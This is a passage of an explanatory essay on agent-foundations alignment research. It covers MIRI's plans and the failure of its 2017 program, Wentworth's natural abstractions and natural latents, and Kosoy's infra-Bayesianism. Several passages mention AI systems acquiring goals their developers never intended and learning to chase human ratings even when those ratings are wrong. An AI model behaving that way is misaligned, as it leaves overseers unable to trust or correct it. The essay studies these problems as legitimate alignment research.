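Dai's main reason was that some safety problems are hard to recognize or explain, so a small team working quickly and in secret could never justifiably believe it had found them all. A careful team would therefore never switch its AI on, which would make the project pointless, and a team that did switch it on would be reckless. Dai compared the problem to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs, invited everyone to attack them, and discovered years later that an assumption was wrong. Cryptography is also much simpler and better understood than AI safety.

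The plan also depended on controversial philosophy. Around 2013 Dai had pointed out that Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff's theory of prediction both looked very good at first and later turned out to be incomplete. He did not see how a team could become confident that its own new ideas were any different. His remaining objections were political: the plan would have given a small group enormous power that most of the public would not have trusted it with, and it encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join a race.

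A commenter also considered whether the mathematics was too hard, though Dai's argument did not depend on that. The mind is complicated and hard to inspect, and nobody knew what values were or how intelligence worked. The commenter wasn't sure, but thought someone might have been able to conclude from this that the problem was too hard, without waiting for MIRI's results.

Steven Byrnes gave the best reply to Dai, in a comment he described as partly devil's advocacy. As he understood it, the plan's supporters had always known that it was very bad and believed that every alternative was worse. Dai therefore has to show that something else would have been better, not just that the plan had faults. Dai preferred to use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more exceptionally intelligent people, and to delay AI until they had grown up. Byrnes thought that such people would speed up dangerous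 AI research along with safety research, as he believed existing geniuses had done, so the world might end up in the same situation sooner.

Other replies concerned what MIRI had committed to. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that MIRI had planned to build such a system itself during the previous decade. He added that Yudkowsky had expressed considerable uncertainty from the beginning, and that MIRI changed course when the work went badly. Another participant argued that a team can try to solve alignment and build nothing if it fails.

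That last reply answers much of Dai's case as it applies to the research. His objections about power and public trust are about using a Friendly AI, which MIRI never came close to having, so someone could accept them all and still want a mathematical theory of agents. His point about hidden mistakes does apply to the theory, but Dai said he would be less worried if thousands of excellent researchers examined a solution over years or decades. This is a reason to do agent foundations openly and slowly, with many more people, whereas MIRI moved towards secrecy and speed in 2017.

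### The 2017 program

By early 2017 MIRI's senior staff expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most subjects, sooner than they had a year or two before. One reason was that AlphaGo had beaten the best human players without a major conceptual breakthrough. MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that it would explore new research directions and keep the work private at least until late that year.

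In the same announcement, MIRI scored its public research on a scale from 1 ("limited progress") to 5 ("sizable progress") and included Soares's forecasts for 2017.

| Research area | 2015: forecast / result | 2016: forecast / result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and models of the world | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 |
| Trust in smarter successors | 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 1 |
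| Tolerance of errors, including corrigibility | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1 |
| Specifying human values | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 1 |

MIRI graded itself, so the scores are not an independent measure, but they show that its leaders thought the theory had advanced quickly in some areas and barely at all in corrigibility. Soares expected fewer new public results in 2017, partly because researchers would spend less time on some areas and partly because he thought progress in those areas would be harder.

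Nate Soares described the private work in his 2018 update. Modern machine learning depends on gradient descent, a procedure that measures a system's errors, adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce them, and repeats this many times. It can produce a very capable system without anyone understanding how that system works. Soares worried that such a system could end up with goals its developers never intended, as humans did under natural selection.

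MIRI wanted to find a basic optimization method as widely applicable as gradient descent, but transparent and easier to align from the start. It did not expect the method to match ordinary machine learning in speed or efficiency, and Soares wrote that the method would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that they could make very transparent, and ran experiments on alignment problems that nobody had yet put into a computer environment. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic.

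The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had begun an earlier version around 2015. The ideas appealed partly because MIRI could use good engineers from many backgrounds, while agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician. In 2018 Soares wrote that none of the researchers expected the work to "die soon".

MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares explained the risk by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster, so publishing a discovery like it would be harmless. Probability theory, however, helped people invent modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble. Its researchers also said they thought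 more freely when they did not have to consider whether each new idea was safe to publish.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would receive less outside criticism, and would find it harder to recruit researchers and show donors that the work deserved support. The policy also leaves outsiders very little evidence to judge what happened next.

The two programs were separate but closely related. Soares told potential recruits that if logical induction didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either, because both were attempts at deconfusion. He reported that he had found a solution to the original tiling problem while working mainly on the new research, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." An expanded version of the agent foundations agenda was still "a major focus", according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018).

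### What "largely failed" meant

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the new program but disappointment with its concrete results. A year later it dropped the program as its main effort. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote the announcement, *2020 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2020), which includes the well-known passage by Soares.

Soares wrote that a project of "non-public-facing research" had "largely failed". The project aimed to find practical foundations for alignable AI without relying on gradient descent. By failure, he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the project to make it their main work. He did not claim that anyone had proved the approach impossible.

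He also did not know why it had failed. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the subject might be too difficult, or the theory behind the work might be wrong. The reason matters to anyone deciding whether to try again. A better team might succeed if MIRI had carried out the work badly, and a team with more time might succeed if the subject was very difficult, but neither would succeed if the theory was wrong. MIRI had published so little of the research that outsiders could not work out which explanation was right.

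MIRI stopped partly because Soares concluded that the work was moving too slowly, given his estimates of when AGI would arrive and how hard alignment was. He thought alignment researchers faced a deadline, so they should abandon a slow project for one with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems. This argument can justify stopping even if the theory is correct, but it depends on a better project being available. MIRI did not have one. Its leaders were still pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and were looking for a new plan.

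Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. Some staff left and others moved to different experiments, but a few kept trying to rescue the 2017 research. Bourgon acknowledged that such attempts would take time away from the search for something better.

Bourgon was much more positive about other work at MIRI. He named two projects as its most interesting public research of 2020, and both continued the program's earlier themes. One was Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, a direct attempt to deal with embedded agency, in which the boundary between agent and environment depends on how someone chooses to divide up a physical situation. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. Bourgon also listed an enlarged version of *Embedded Agency* and a new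 decision theory argument by Demski.

### How readers merged the two programs

MIRI said clearly in its newsletter that it was scaling back the research it had described in the 2018 update, but some readers still thought it had given up on agent foundations. Soon afterwards, a LessWrong user posted the question *What Are Some Alternative Approaches to Understanding Agency/Intelligence?*, explaining that MIRI had "apparently" abandoned its main approach to understanding agency.

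A MIRI staff member replied that this was a misunderstanding, because MIRI was cutting back the directions it had begun in 2017 and was still working on agent foundations and embedded agency. The user answered that by "agent foundations" they had meant any attempt to understand what agency is at a basic level. The 2017 program fit that definition, so the original remark was partly right. But "agent foundations" was also the name of MIRI's older agenda, which the announcement had not declared a failure.

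In December 2020, MIRI's leaders announced that they had lost hope in one research program, but they praised new results from the other, agent foundations. Confusing the two makes the 2024 closure of the agent foundations team look long overdue, because it implies that MIRI kept the team for three and a half years after losing faith in its work.

The failure of the 2017 program is still some evidence about agent foundations, because the same people led both and expected both to reduce the same confusions. The strength of that evidence depends on which of Soares's three explanations was correct. Agent foundations had stopped being MIRI's main focus in 2017, and a staff member later wrote that the institute as a whole had moved away from that agenda years earlier. The argument that results were needed by a deadline applied to any slow research, and MIRI's leaders made a similar argument about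 agent foundations in 2024.

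## The natural abstractions agenda and its results

John Wentworth, like MIRI, has looked for a theory of agents. He began working on natural abstractions around 2020, and in recent years he has worked with David Lorell. He also thinks, as MIRI does, that people are too confused about agency to align a very capable AI reliably. Because his starting point is different, his results are some evidence about whether MIRI's difficulties came from the subject or from MIRI's approach.

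### Starting from things that exist

MIRI usually began with a property that an ideal agent should have, such as justified trust in its successors, and looked for mathematics that would provide it. Wentworth instead studies existing physical systems and trained networks and asks what structure they share. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he discussed agency in bacteria searching for sugar and in financial markets.

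An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what is useful for prediction. For example, an engineer can predict what a computer will do from the voltages on its chips, without following every electron. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world largely determines which summaries are useful, so many different minds will arrive at the same ones. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates this with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each of its hairs moves, because noise soon wipes out the hairs' effects. The same is true for most other creatures that deal with the cat, whatever they want.

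Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the hypothesis combines two claims. The first, which they call universality, is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The second is that these abstractions can be described mathematically as information that many parts of a system share. For example, someone can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but can't work out the velocity of one atom from the atoms elsewhere. Universality could be true even if this description is wrong, because minds might converge for reasons that Wentworth's mathematics doesn't capture.

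Wentworth also tested an obvious definition of an agent, a system that contains a model of the world, on the bacterium *E. coli*. He took the equations biologists use for how it steers towards food and searched them for a simple kind of probabilistic model. In *The Plan* (2023), the fullest account of his strategy, he explained that the calculation was extremely unstable because the definition didn't determine which model the equations contained. He concluded that the definition lacked something people rely on when they recognize an agent. One candidate was a requirement that the variables in an agent's model correspond to real things around it, and what counts as a "thing" is a question about abstraction.

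Several of MIRI's problems raise the question of how high-level concepts correspond to the physical world. A theory of tiling agents needs a definition of "copy" that works for bacteria, whose copies are never exact to the atom. Similarly, people want the tree they planted to be healthy, not just to believe that it is, even though "tree" is a concept in their heads and not a variable in the laws of physics.

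### The plan

Wentworth's plan for alignment has four steps:

1. Understand abstraction and agency well enough to know what a concept inside a mind is.
2. Use that understanding to make interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, reliable even in unfamiliar situations.
3. Look through an AI's own concepts for one that would make a good goal.
4. Change the AI so that its general ability to search for plans works towards that goal.

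He considers this only one of many possible routes, and works on abstraction because he expects nearly every workable route to need it.

Interpretability researchers usually decide in advance what the units of a network are, such as single neurons or directions in its activation space. These units often respond to several unrelated things. Many people conclude from this that the world is too complicated for clean concepts, but Wentworth concludes that the researchers picked the wrong units, and he wants a theory that would identify the right ones.

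Wentworth also wants definitions of the concepts alignment depends on that still work when someone tries hard to defeat them. He wants them to be as robust as mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another in any way. Suppose engineers are building a secure device that leaks some radio signals. If the mutual information between the leaked signal and the data inside is zero, no spy can learn anything about the data from the signal. Zero correlation would be a weaker guarantee, because a spy might still recover the data from subtler statistics.

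He hopes for a "grand theorem" that training and evolution tend to produce internal structures that match the natural abstractions in the environment. With such a theorem, researchers would know which structures to look for in a network and what those structures represent.

If human concepts are natural, ordinary training might give an AI a good goal without any of this. Wentworth put the chance of that at roughly 10%. He expects AI systems to learn human concepts. But people who rate an AI's behavior make systematic mistakes, and training would teach the AI to aim for high ratings even when those ratings are wrong.

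### The Telephone Theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth treated the physical world as a very long game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and it usually comes out garbled. The original message is M₀, and each later version (M₁, M₂ and so on) depends only on the one before.

1. The mutual information between M₀ and the latest version can stay the same or fall, but it can never rise.
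2. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach some limit.
3. Close to that limit, each step loses almost nothing. Any information that survives for long is therefore information that the later steps pass on almost perfectly.
4. A step passes on information perfectly only if some quantity computed from one message always equals a quantity computed from the next, and this shared quantity carries all the surviving information about M₀.

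So over a long enough distance, a system either conserves a piece of information or loses it completely.

In a box of gas, for example, the "messages" are the states of all the molecules at successive moments. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so an observer who starts with a tiny error soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. Unless an observer knows the starting state perfectly, these are all it can use to predict the gas much later, even if it is a superintelligence.

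One complication is that a quantity may be conserved only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with variance σ². No single string preserves the original length, but the average of all the strings preserves it quite well. Because the number of strings doubles each round, the errors add σ²/2, then σ²/4, then σ²/8 to the variance of the average. Over endless rounds this adds up to σ², so the average is still as accurate as one direct measurement of the original.

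The theorem is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it. A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics nearly tautological, because it is enough to remember whatever helps predict M₀, and information can't shrink forever. The commenter had no idea how anyone would find the conserved quantities in a general system. That is a serious gap, because Wentworth wanted to explain concepts like trees and cars, and physicists already knew what a gas conserves.

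### The reviews of March 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner published the first full proof of the theorem along with their critique. They noted that the theorem concerns infinite distance, while useful concepts work at ordinary distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before that information could matter in another galaxy. One of Wentworth's main claims was that a small summary captures everything relevant far away, and he had written that this was "basically proven". The critics replied that the theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary. Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited.

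Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the agenda in the same month. He had developed the same hope independently at MIRI years earlier, but his own attempts had failed. He questioned Wentworth online and throughout a shared journey of about 36 hours. He concluded that Wentworth had good intuitions and an interesting direction, but that the technical ideas were "oversold and underwhelming".

One of his examples was Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose a trader offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The trader then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses. Both deals together would have made each of them $2 richer. Soares pointed out that if Alice and Bob reasoned well, they would accept both deals or agree in advance to share the gains. Wentworth changed his mind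 during the conversation.

Soares's main complaint was that a later theorem on redundant information required infinitely many variables, and he couldn't get an approximate version to work for finitely many. There are only finitely many windows in the world, so the theorem didn't help him understand the concept of a window. He also examined a result showing that if a small summary of some data exists, the data mostly follow a convenient type of probability distribution. Soares objected that this result assumes small summaries exist, when their existence is what needs explaining. Wentworth accepted that this was a big gap. He also told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof connecting the result to redundant information was wrong, and that the connection itself was about 80% likely to be false.

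Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that vague claims are hard to correct, because a critic has to refute every possible reading. Wentworth agreed with much of their critique but defended his informal style. He thought writing full proofs before knowing the right definitions wasted effort, and that academics care too much about making their work hard to attack. He had hoped that a mathematician would tidy up his work, but about 18 months passed before his critics wrote out the first full proofs of the two main theorems.

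Soares, Chan, Lang and Jenner all wanted the research to continue. They considered abstraction an important subject, and their objections were about how much Wentworth had shown.

### Natural latents

Wentworth's next idea, the natural latent, dealt with the problem of infinity. A latent is a variable that someone uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. It is natural over several parts of a system if it meets two conditions:

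- **Mediation:** once someone knows the latent, the parts are independent, so one part gives no further information about another.
- **Redundancy:** someone can recover the latent from what remains when any one part is left out.

The main theorem requires a stronger form of redundancy, in which each part is enough by itself. The stronger and weaker forms are the same when there are only two parts, since leaving one out leaves only the other.

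If a coin of unknown bias *b* is flipped 1,000 times, the first 500 flips and the last 500 can be treated as the two parts. The halves are independent given *b*, so mediation holds exactly. Either half alone also gives an estimate of *b* with a standard error of √(*b*(1 − *b*)/500), which is at most 0.022, so *b* can still be approximately recovered if the other half is lost. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent.

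Other summaries of the same flips meet only one of the two conditions. The exact number of heads in the first half satisfies mediation, but nobody can recover it from the second half. Whether the coin favors heads is usually easy to recover from either half, but knowing it doesn't make the halves independent. Someone who knows that the coin favors heads will predict the second half better if they also know that the first half had 450 heads.

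*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses this idea to determine when one mind can be sure that another mind's concepts contain its own. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may explain these predictions with different latents, but each latent must satisfy mediation. The paper proves that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

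The proof is short. If Alice's latent is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine it. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so anything they have in common must go through his latent, which therefore determines Alice's. For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. A guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use therefore requires X₁ alone to determine Alice's latent. By the same argument, X₂ alone must determine it, which gives the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each one's latent determines the other's.

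The theorem also works when the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias she considers equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the second batch alone, the average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first is only 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then implies that, given the coin's bias, the uncertainty is at most twice that amount, about 0.12 bits.

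This result improves on those Soares reviewed. It needs only two parts, covers approximate cases and has explicit bounds, so the objection about infinitely many windows does not apply. His question about why small summaries exist is still open. Wentworth and Lorell state that many systems have no natural latent, and they give only informal reasons to expect one in a gas or a loaded die. They also argue only informally that real minds will use natural latents where they exist, for example because a mind that can pass on only a little information will tend to pass on the smallest sufficient summary.

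Two of Chan, Lang and Jenner's earlier objections also apply to the 2025 theorem. One is that the right answer depends on how someone divides the world into parts. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information, because either one reveals the side. But a physicist could equally well describe the particles by their center of mass and the distance between them, and then the shared information can disappear. Wentworth replied that influences in our universe travel locally, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide it. One of the critics was not convinced, since physicists find centers of mass perfectly reasonable. The theorem avoids the dispute by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on the parts.

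Their other objection was that information theory ignores how hard something is to compute. A cryptographic function can scramble a message so that the result completely determines the original, but nobody can recover it in practice. So Alice's concept could be a function of Bob's even if no one could ever compute the translation. This matters a great deal for a plan that depends on reading an AI's concepts.

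### Wentworth's own account of progress

Natural latents were the main achievement of 2023, and Wentworth thought they had basically solved the problem of approximation. He and Lorell then spent three or four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to apply the theory by building an image editor. It was meant to find natural latents inside an image-generating network so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. They tried the easiest methods first. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that Wentworth called the project a pretty major mistake. He estimated that it went about as well as an earlier experiment on a small network trained on handwritten digits, which he had considered a success because his goal was much more modest. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

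In December 2024 Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome from AI at "definitely below 50%". He had largely given up hope that alignment research would settle on a shared framework and then speed up. He and Lorell estimated that they would have to become three or four times as productive to be roughly on track. He thought they probably had around ten years, but only two or three if the new reasoning models were as important as their supporters believed. He expected the excitement to fade and an AI winter to follow within about a year, which did not happen.

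*The Plan* (2025) calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far. By then Wentworth and Lorell were mainly looking for the next one, and they did not know what it would be. They listed what the theory of natural latents does not provide:

- **Representations.** The theory identifies what information a mind should keep, but not the form in which the mind should store it.
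- **Laws.** It may show that pressure and temperature belong in a theory of gases, but not how they are related.
- **Sampling.** Given a high-level description, it provides no efficient way to generate the low-level details of a small region so that they fit their surroundings.

They also wanted to know why engineers and scientists so often draw complicated systems as boxes connected by lines. A commenter suggested that it is because people can't follow many interactions at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because it would need an enormous number of arrows. If the commenter is right, some abstractions that look natural depend on human limitations.

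These gaps concern what Wentworth and Lorell call the territory-first approach, which starts from physical systems. They had made even less progress on the mind-first approach, which the grand theorem also requires. That approach studies how networks come to represent the patterns in their training data.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the agenda. It also lists related work by Sam Eisenstat, who developed condensation, a theory of concepts, and by a group that includes Garrabrant and Lang. A co-author of the 2023 critique later wrote that interest had probably declined, partly because Wentworth was writing less about the subject and no longer mentored new researchers in a major training program.

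Although Wentworth started from physical systems, he ran into some of the same difficulties as MIRI. He has a clean theorem about idealized reasoners, as MIRI did with logical induction, and his one serious attempt to build something with it failed. But the theorem's final form came out more than a year after MIRI closed its agent foundations team, which shows that two people could still make progress on a basic question about minds.

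### Tests on neural networks

Other researchers have tested universality without using Wentworth's mathematics. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that AI models become more alike internally as they become more capable, even when some work with images and others with text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that minds tend to converge. Later findings have been more complicated.

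Two common methods for comparing models measure different things. One checks whether each item has the same nearest neighbors in both models, for example whether both place "cat" close to "dog". The other, centered kernel alignment, compares the whole arrangement of items and gives a score from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), from a group based mainly at EPFL and the University of Basel, argued that the convergence is local. After a statistical correction, larger models still shared more nearest neighbors, but the increase in overall similarity largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, then studied dozens of vision and language models and found that the correction can itself remove the increase, because of how it treats the best score among a model's many layers. They concluded that overall convergence is still an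 open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the earlier comparisons varied more than scale, because the local measure used only relations between items while the global ones also depended on exact distances. The paper therefore tests relations and distances separately at each scale.

Similar representations may also have causes other than the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864 for overall similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore came from the networks' shared design, and training made the models less similar. So a high score doesn't prove that models have learned the same concepts, although this result doesn't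 rule out agreement about nearest neighbors.

Shared training data is another possible cause. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four language models reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one, Mistral, reliably grouped synonyms. A model that had learned the concept itself should recognize synonyms, whereas one that had only learned which words tend to appear together would do better with topics. According to the paper, the results for most of the models are closer to the second explanation, but the question remains open.

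*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found that brain activity in native speakers of three languages lined up along shared conceptual features. The paper suggests this is partly because people in different cultures live with similar structures, such as families, and so form similar concepts. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human concepts even if a mind that learned directly from the physical world would not.

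Wentworth thinks researchers should study image models for much the same reason. Words are already human abstractions, while pixels are closer to the physical objects he wants to understand. An interpretability researcher replied that text is also closely tied to the structure of the world, so the general laws of how networks learn should be much the same for both. Chan, Lang and Jenner point to AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human text, and still came to represent concepts that human players use. As evidence against strong universality, they cite a 2023 finding by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda that networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, could still learn different representations of a mathematical task.

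On the whole, these experiments support a weak version of universality, in which capable models share a good deal of structure. They don't show that the shared structure consists of natural latents, because none of them tested for that. It is also unclear what result would count against the hypothesis. In a discussion of *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), its author asked what would count as evidence against it if examples of systems with different abstractions did not.

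### Human values as a target

Human values may not be natural concepts, even if many other concepts are. A commenter on the 2025 edition of *The Plan* argued that concepts such as love and humor depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind might not find them natural. How people's values would change with more knowledge and reflection also seems to depend on the human mind. Developers would then have to give the AI an indirect goal, such as whatever people would want after long reflection, and the commenter doubted that an AI would form that concept by itself.

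Another participant answered that an AI built like a human mind would be more likely to contain human values, but that its developers would still have to find them and make them the AI's goal. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that copying the human mind would be enough, but it doesn't answer the original objection, since Wentworth's plan can't succeed if the AI has no suitable concept to find. Soares had a similar doubt in 2023. He guessed that there are a great many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind uses depends heavily on its design, training and goals.

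The last step of the plan also assumes that developers can redirect an AI's search. One commenter doubted that any small edit could do this, because a mind's values are spread messily throughout it. A defender replied that people can easily make plans for goals they don't have, so their planning ability must be easy to redirect, at least for a while. The critic was inclined to accept this for ten minutes but not for 50 years, and gave the example of a person who will spend that long alone on an island with plenty of food. The critic doubted that a small change to the person's brain could make them spend much of that time on one hard problem in number theory. To solve it, they would need the freedom to decide which questions are worth asking, and they would eventually ask why they were working on this problem at all. Stopping them from asking would probably ruin their mathematics as well.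 Wentworth thinks reliable interpretability would be very valuable even if AI systems turned out to have no such general search to redirect.

### How minds learn

Wentworth and Lorell think the mind-first approach probably needs singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how the shape of a learning problem affects what a network learns. A commenter replied that the basic theory describes an ideal learner that compares all possible settings of a network, while real networks improve by small local steps. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, a local method would need something like e^(1000*c*) steps to find it, where *c* is a constant that depends on the method. If the network can instead learn the solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the number falls to around e^(50*c*). The commenter had not worked this out rigorously, but it suggests that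 a concept could summarize the world very well even though no network would ever learn it.

Vanessa Kosoy made a broader version of this point in a comment on Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique. She argued that if the claim is that all minds learn the same abstractions, researchers need to study which abstractions a mind can learn, and how much data and computing power it needs to learn them. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't address this, because it assumes both have already learned to predict the world.

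## The learning-theoretic agenda and its results

Kosoy's program begins with the question of what a mind can learn, and how fast. Kosoy, who works in the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Israel, first described her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and updated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023). Like MIRI, she wants a general mathematical theory of agents, and she uses the faults of AIXI to work out what such a theory still lacks. Unlike MIRI, which took much of its mathematics from logic, she draws on learning theory, which studies how much data and computing power a learner needs to perform well.

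### Why Kosoy starts from learning

Kosoy considers an agent to have learned a fact when it acts in the best way for a world where that fact holds. Theorists measure how far a learner falls short of this by its regret, the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret. Suppose the best policy earns $1 a round, and a theorem limits regret to 10√T dollars after T rounds. After 100 rounds the limit is $100, which is all the best policy would have earned, so the theorem guarantees nothing. After a million rounds the limit is $10,000 out of $1 million, so the learner must have earned at least 99% of what was possible.

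With a bound like this, people can work out how long they have to wait, which they can't do from the guarantees of logical induction. Developers who expect an AI to learn human values, for example, need to know whether it will have enough information to do so in a practical amount of time. Kosoy also objected that logical induction is only about beliefs, while she wanted guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals.

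She compares the purpose of such theorems to that of security proofs in cryptography. A proof that a design is aligned would still depend on assumptions, just as a provably secure protocol can't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. But people could concentrate on checking those assumptions instead of trusting a long chain of informal arguments. She also expects the theory to help people who never calculate anything with it, the way concepts like heat and entropy help an engineer think about engines.

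Kosoy thought this path was more concrete than MIRI's leaders did. Soares had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a program doesn't help much. Kosoy replied that her agenda contained many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel, and her overview lists at least 18 research directions. She also thought that a pretty good theory of deep learning would more likely than not emerge within a decade, which might show how real systems approximate her ideal agents. By 2023 she had met no obstacle that made her doubt the whole approach. She was fairly optimistic that it would lead to a solution to alignment, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time, since most of the work was still ahead.

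Regret bounds have limits. Some worlds contain traps, which are choices an agent can't reverse. Suppose one door leads to permanent happiness and another to permanent misery, and the agent can't tell which is which. No agent can have low regret in both possible worlds, because it gets only one try. The usual theorems assume there are no traps. Even without traps, some worlds are slow to learn. A 20-bit password takes only 20 bits to describe, but guessing it takes about half a million attempts on average, so no theorem can guarantee that an agent will learn every simple world quickly.

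### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Regret bounds for ordinary learners also assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. When none of them is, theorists call the situation non-realizable. Brittany Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) that no agent can treat every environment as possible. Demski and Garrabrant had already pointed out that an agent smaller than its world cannot include the real environment among its hypotheses.

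The agent's own presence in the world makes this worse. If a hypothesis contained a perfect model of the agent, the agent could look up what it was going to do and do the opposite. Two agents that try to model each other also get stuck in the loop that MIRI's reflective oracles were meant to avoid. Kosoy points out that those oracles work only if all the agents use the same one, as if one designer had coordinated them.

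David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied infra-Bayesianism for about three months with Kosoy as his mentor, explains in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) why a learner with many good hypotheses may still behave foolishly in worlds it has left out. Suppose that under each of an agent's hypotheses, the bits it observes are independent, like flips of a possibly biased coin. The agent acts foolishly as long as the bits alternate perfectly (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on), and always acts sensibly once the pattern breaks. With a fair coin, this happens so quickly that the agent wastes only two rounds on average. Its regret is tiny under every hypothesis it has, so it counts as a good learner. But in a world where the bits always alternate, it acts foolishly forever.

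Adding a hypothesis about alternating bits only moves the problem to another pattern. The agent might behave foolishly when the 1s fall exactly on the square-free positions, those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. A person could easily describe this pattern even though the agent assigns it almost no probability. Matolcsi admits that the example is contrived and that training might never produce an agent with such an odd weakness. The example still refutes the idea that low regret on a list of hypotheses guarantees good behavior outside that list.

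### Using sets of probabilities

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to get guarantees in these situations. They published its foundations in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), and MIRI praised the work that year. Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that its central idea comes from imprecise probability theory, which mostly economists and decision theorists had used. An agent can know one regularity without assigning a probability to anything else.

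For example, an agent might face a sequence of 1,000 bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule it could learn. Before each bit, the agent may bet on it or pass. A correct bet wins $1, a wrong bet loses $2, and passing costs nothing. A sensible agent should bet on 0 at the even positions and collect $500.

An ordinary Bayesian learner must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, and this can distort its beliefs about the even ones. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses. In the first, the odd bits are fair coin flips and the even bits are always 0. In the second, the odd bits are always 1 and each even bit has a 60% chance of being 0. If the first 20 odd bits are all 1 and the first 20 even bits are all 0, the second hypothesis gives each pair a probability of 0.6, while the first gives it 0.5. After 20 pairs, the learner favors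 the second by about 38 to 1. It now expects to lose money on average by betting on an even bit, so it doesn't bet, even though every even bit so far has been 0.

Infra-Bayesianism changes the procedure in three steps.

1. **Replace the single distribution with a set.** The hypothesis "the even bits are 0" becomes the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0. In some members of the set the odd bits are coin flips, and in others they spell out messages in Morse code. The agent does not consider any member more likely than another.
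2. **Score each policy by its worst expected result in the set.** If the agent bets on 0 every time, it wins $500 on the even bits, but could lose $1,000 if all the odd bits are 1, so its score is −$500. If it never bets, its score is 0. If it bets on 0 at the even positions and passes at the odd ones, it gets $500 whatever the odd bits are, and no policy scores higher.
3. **Define regret against that best score.** The agent's regret is $500 minus what it earns in the worst case the hypothesis allows.

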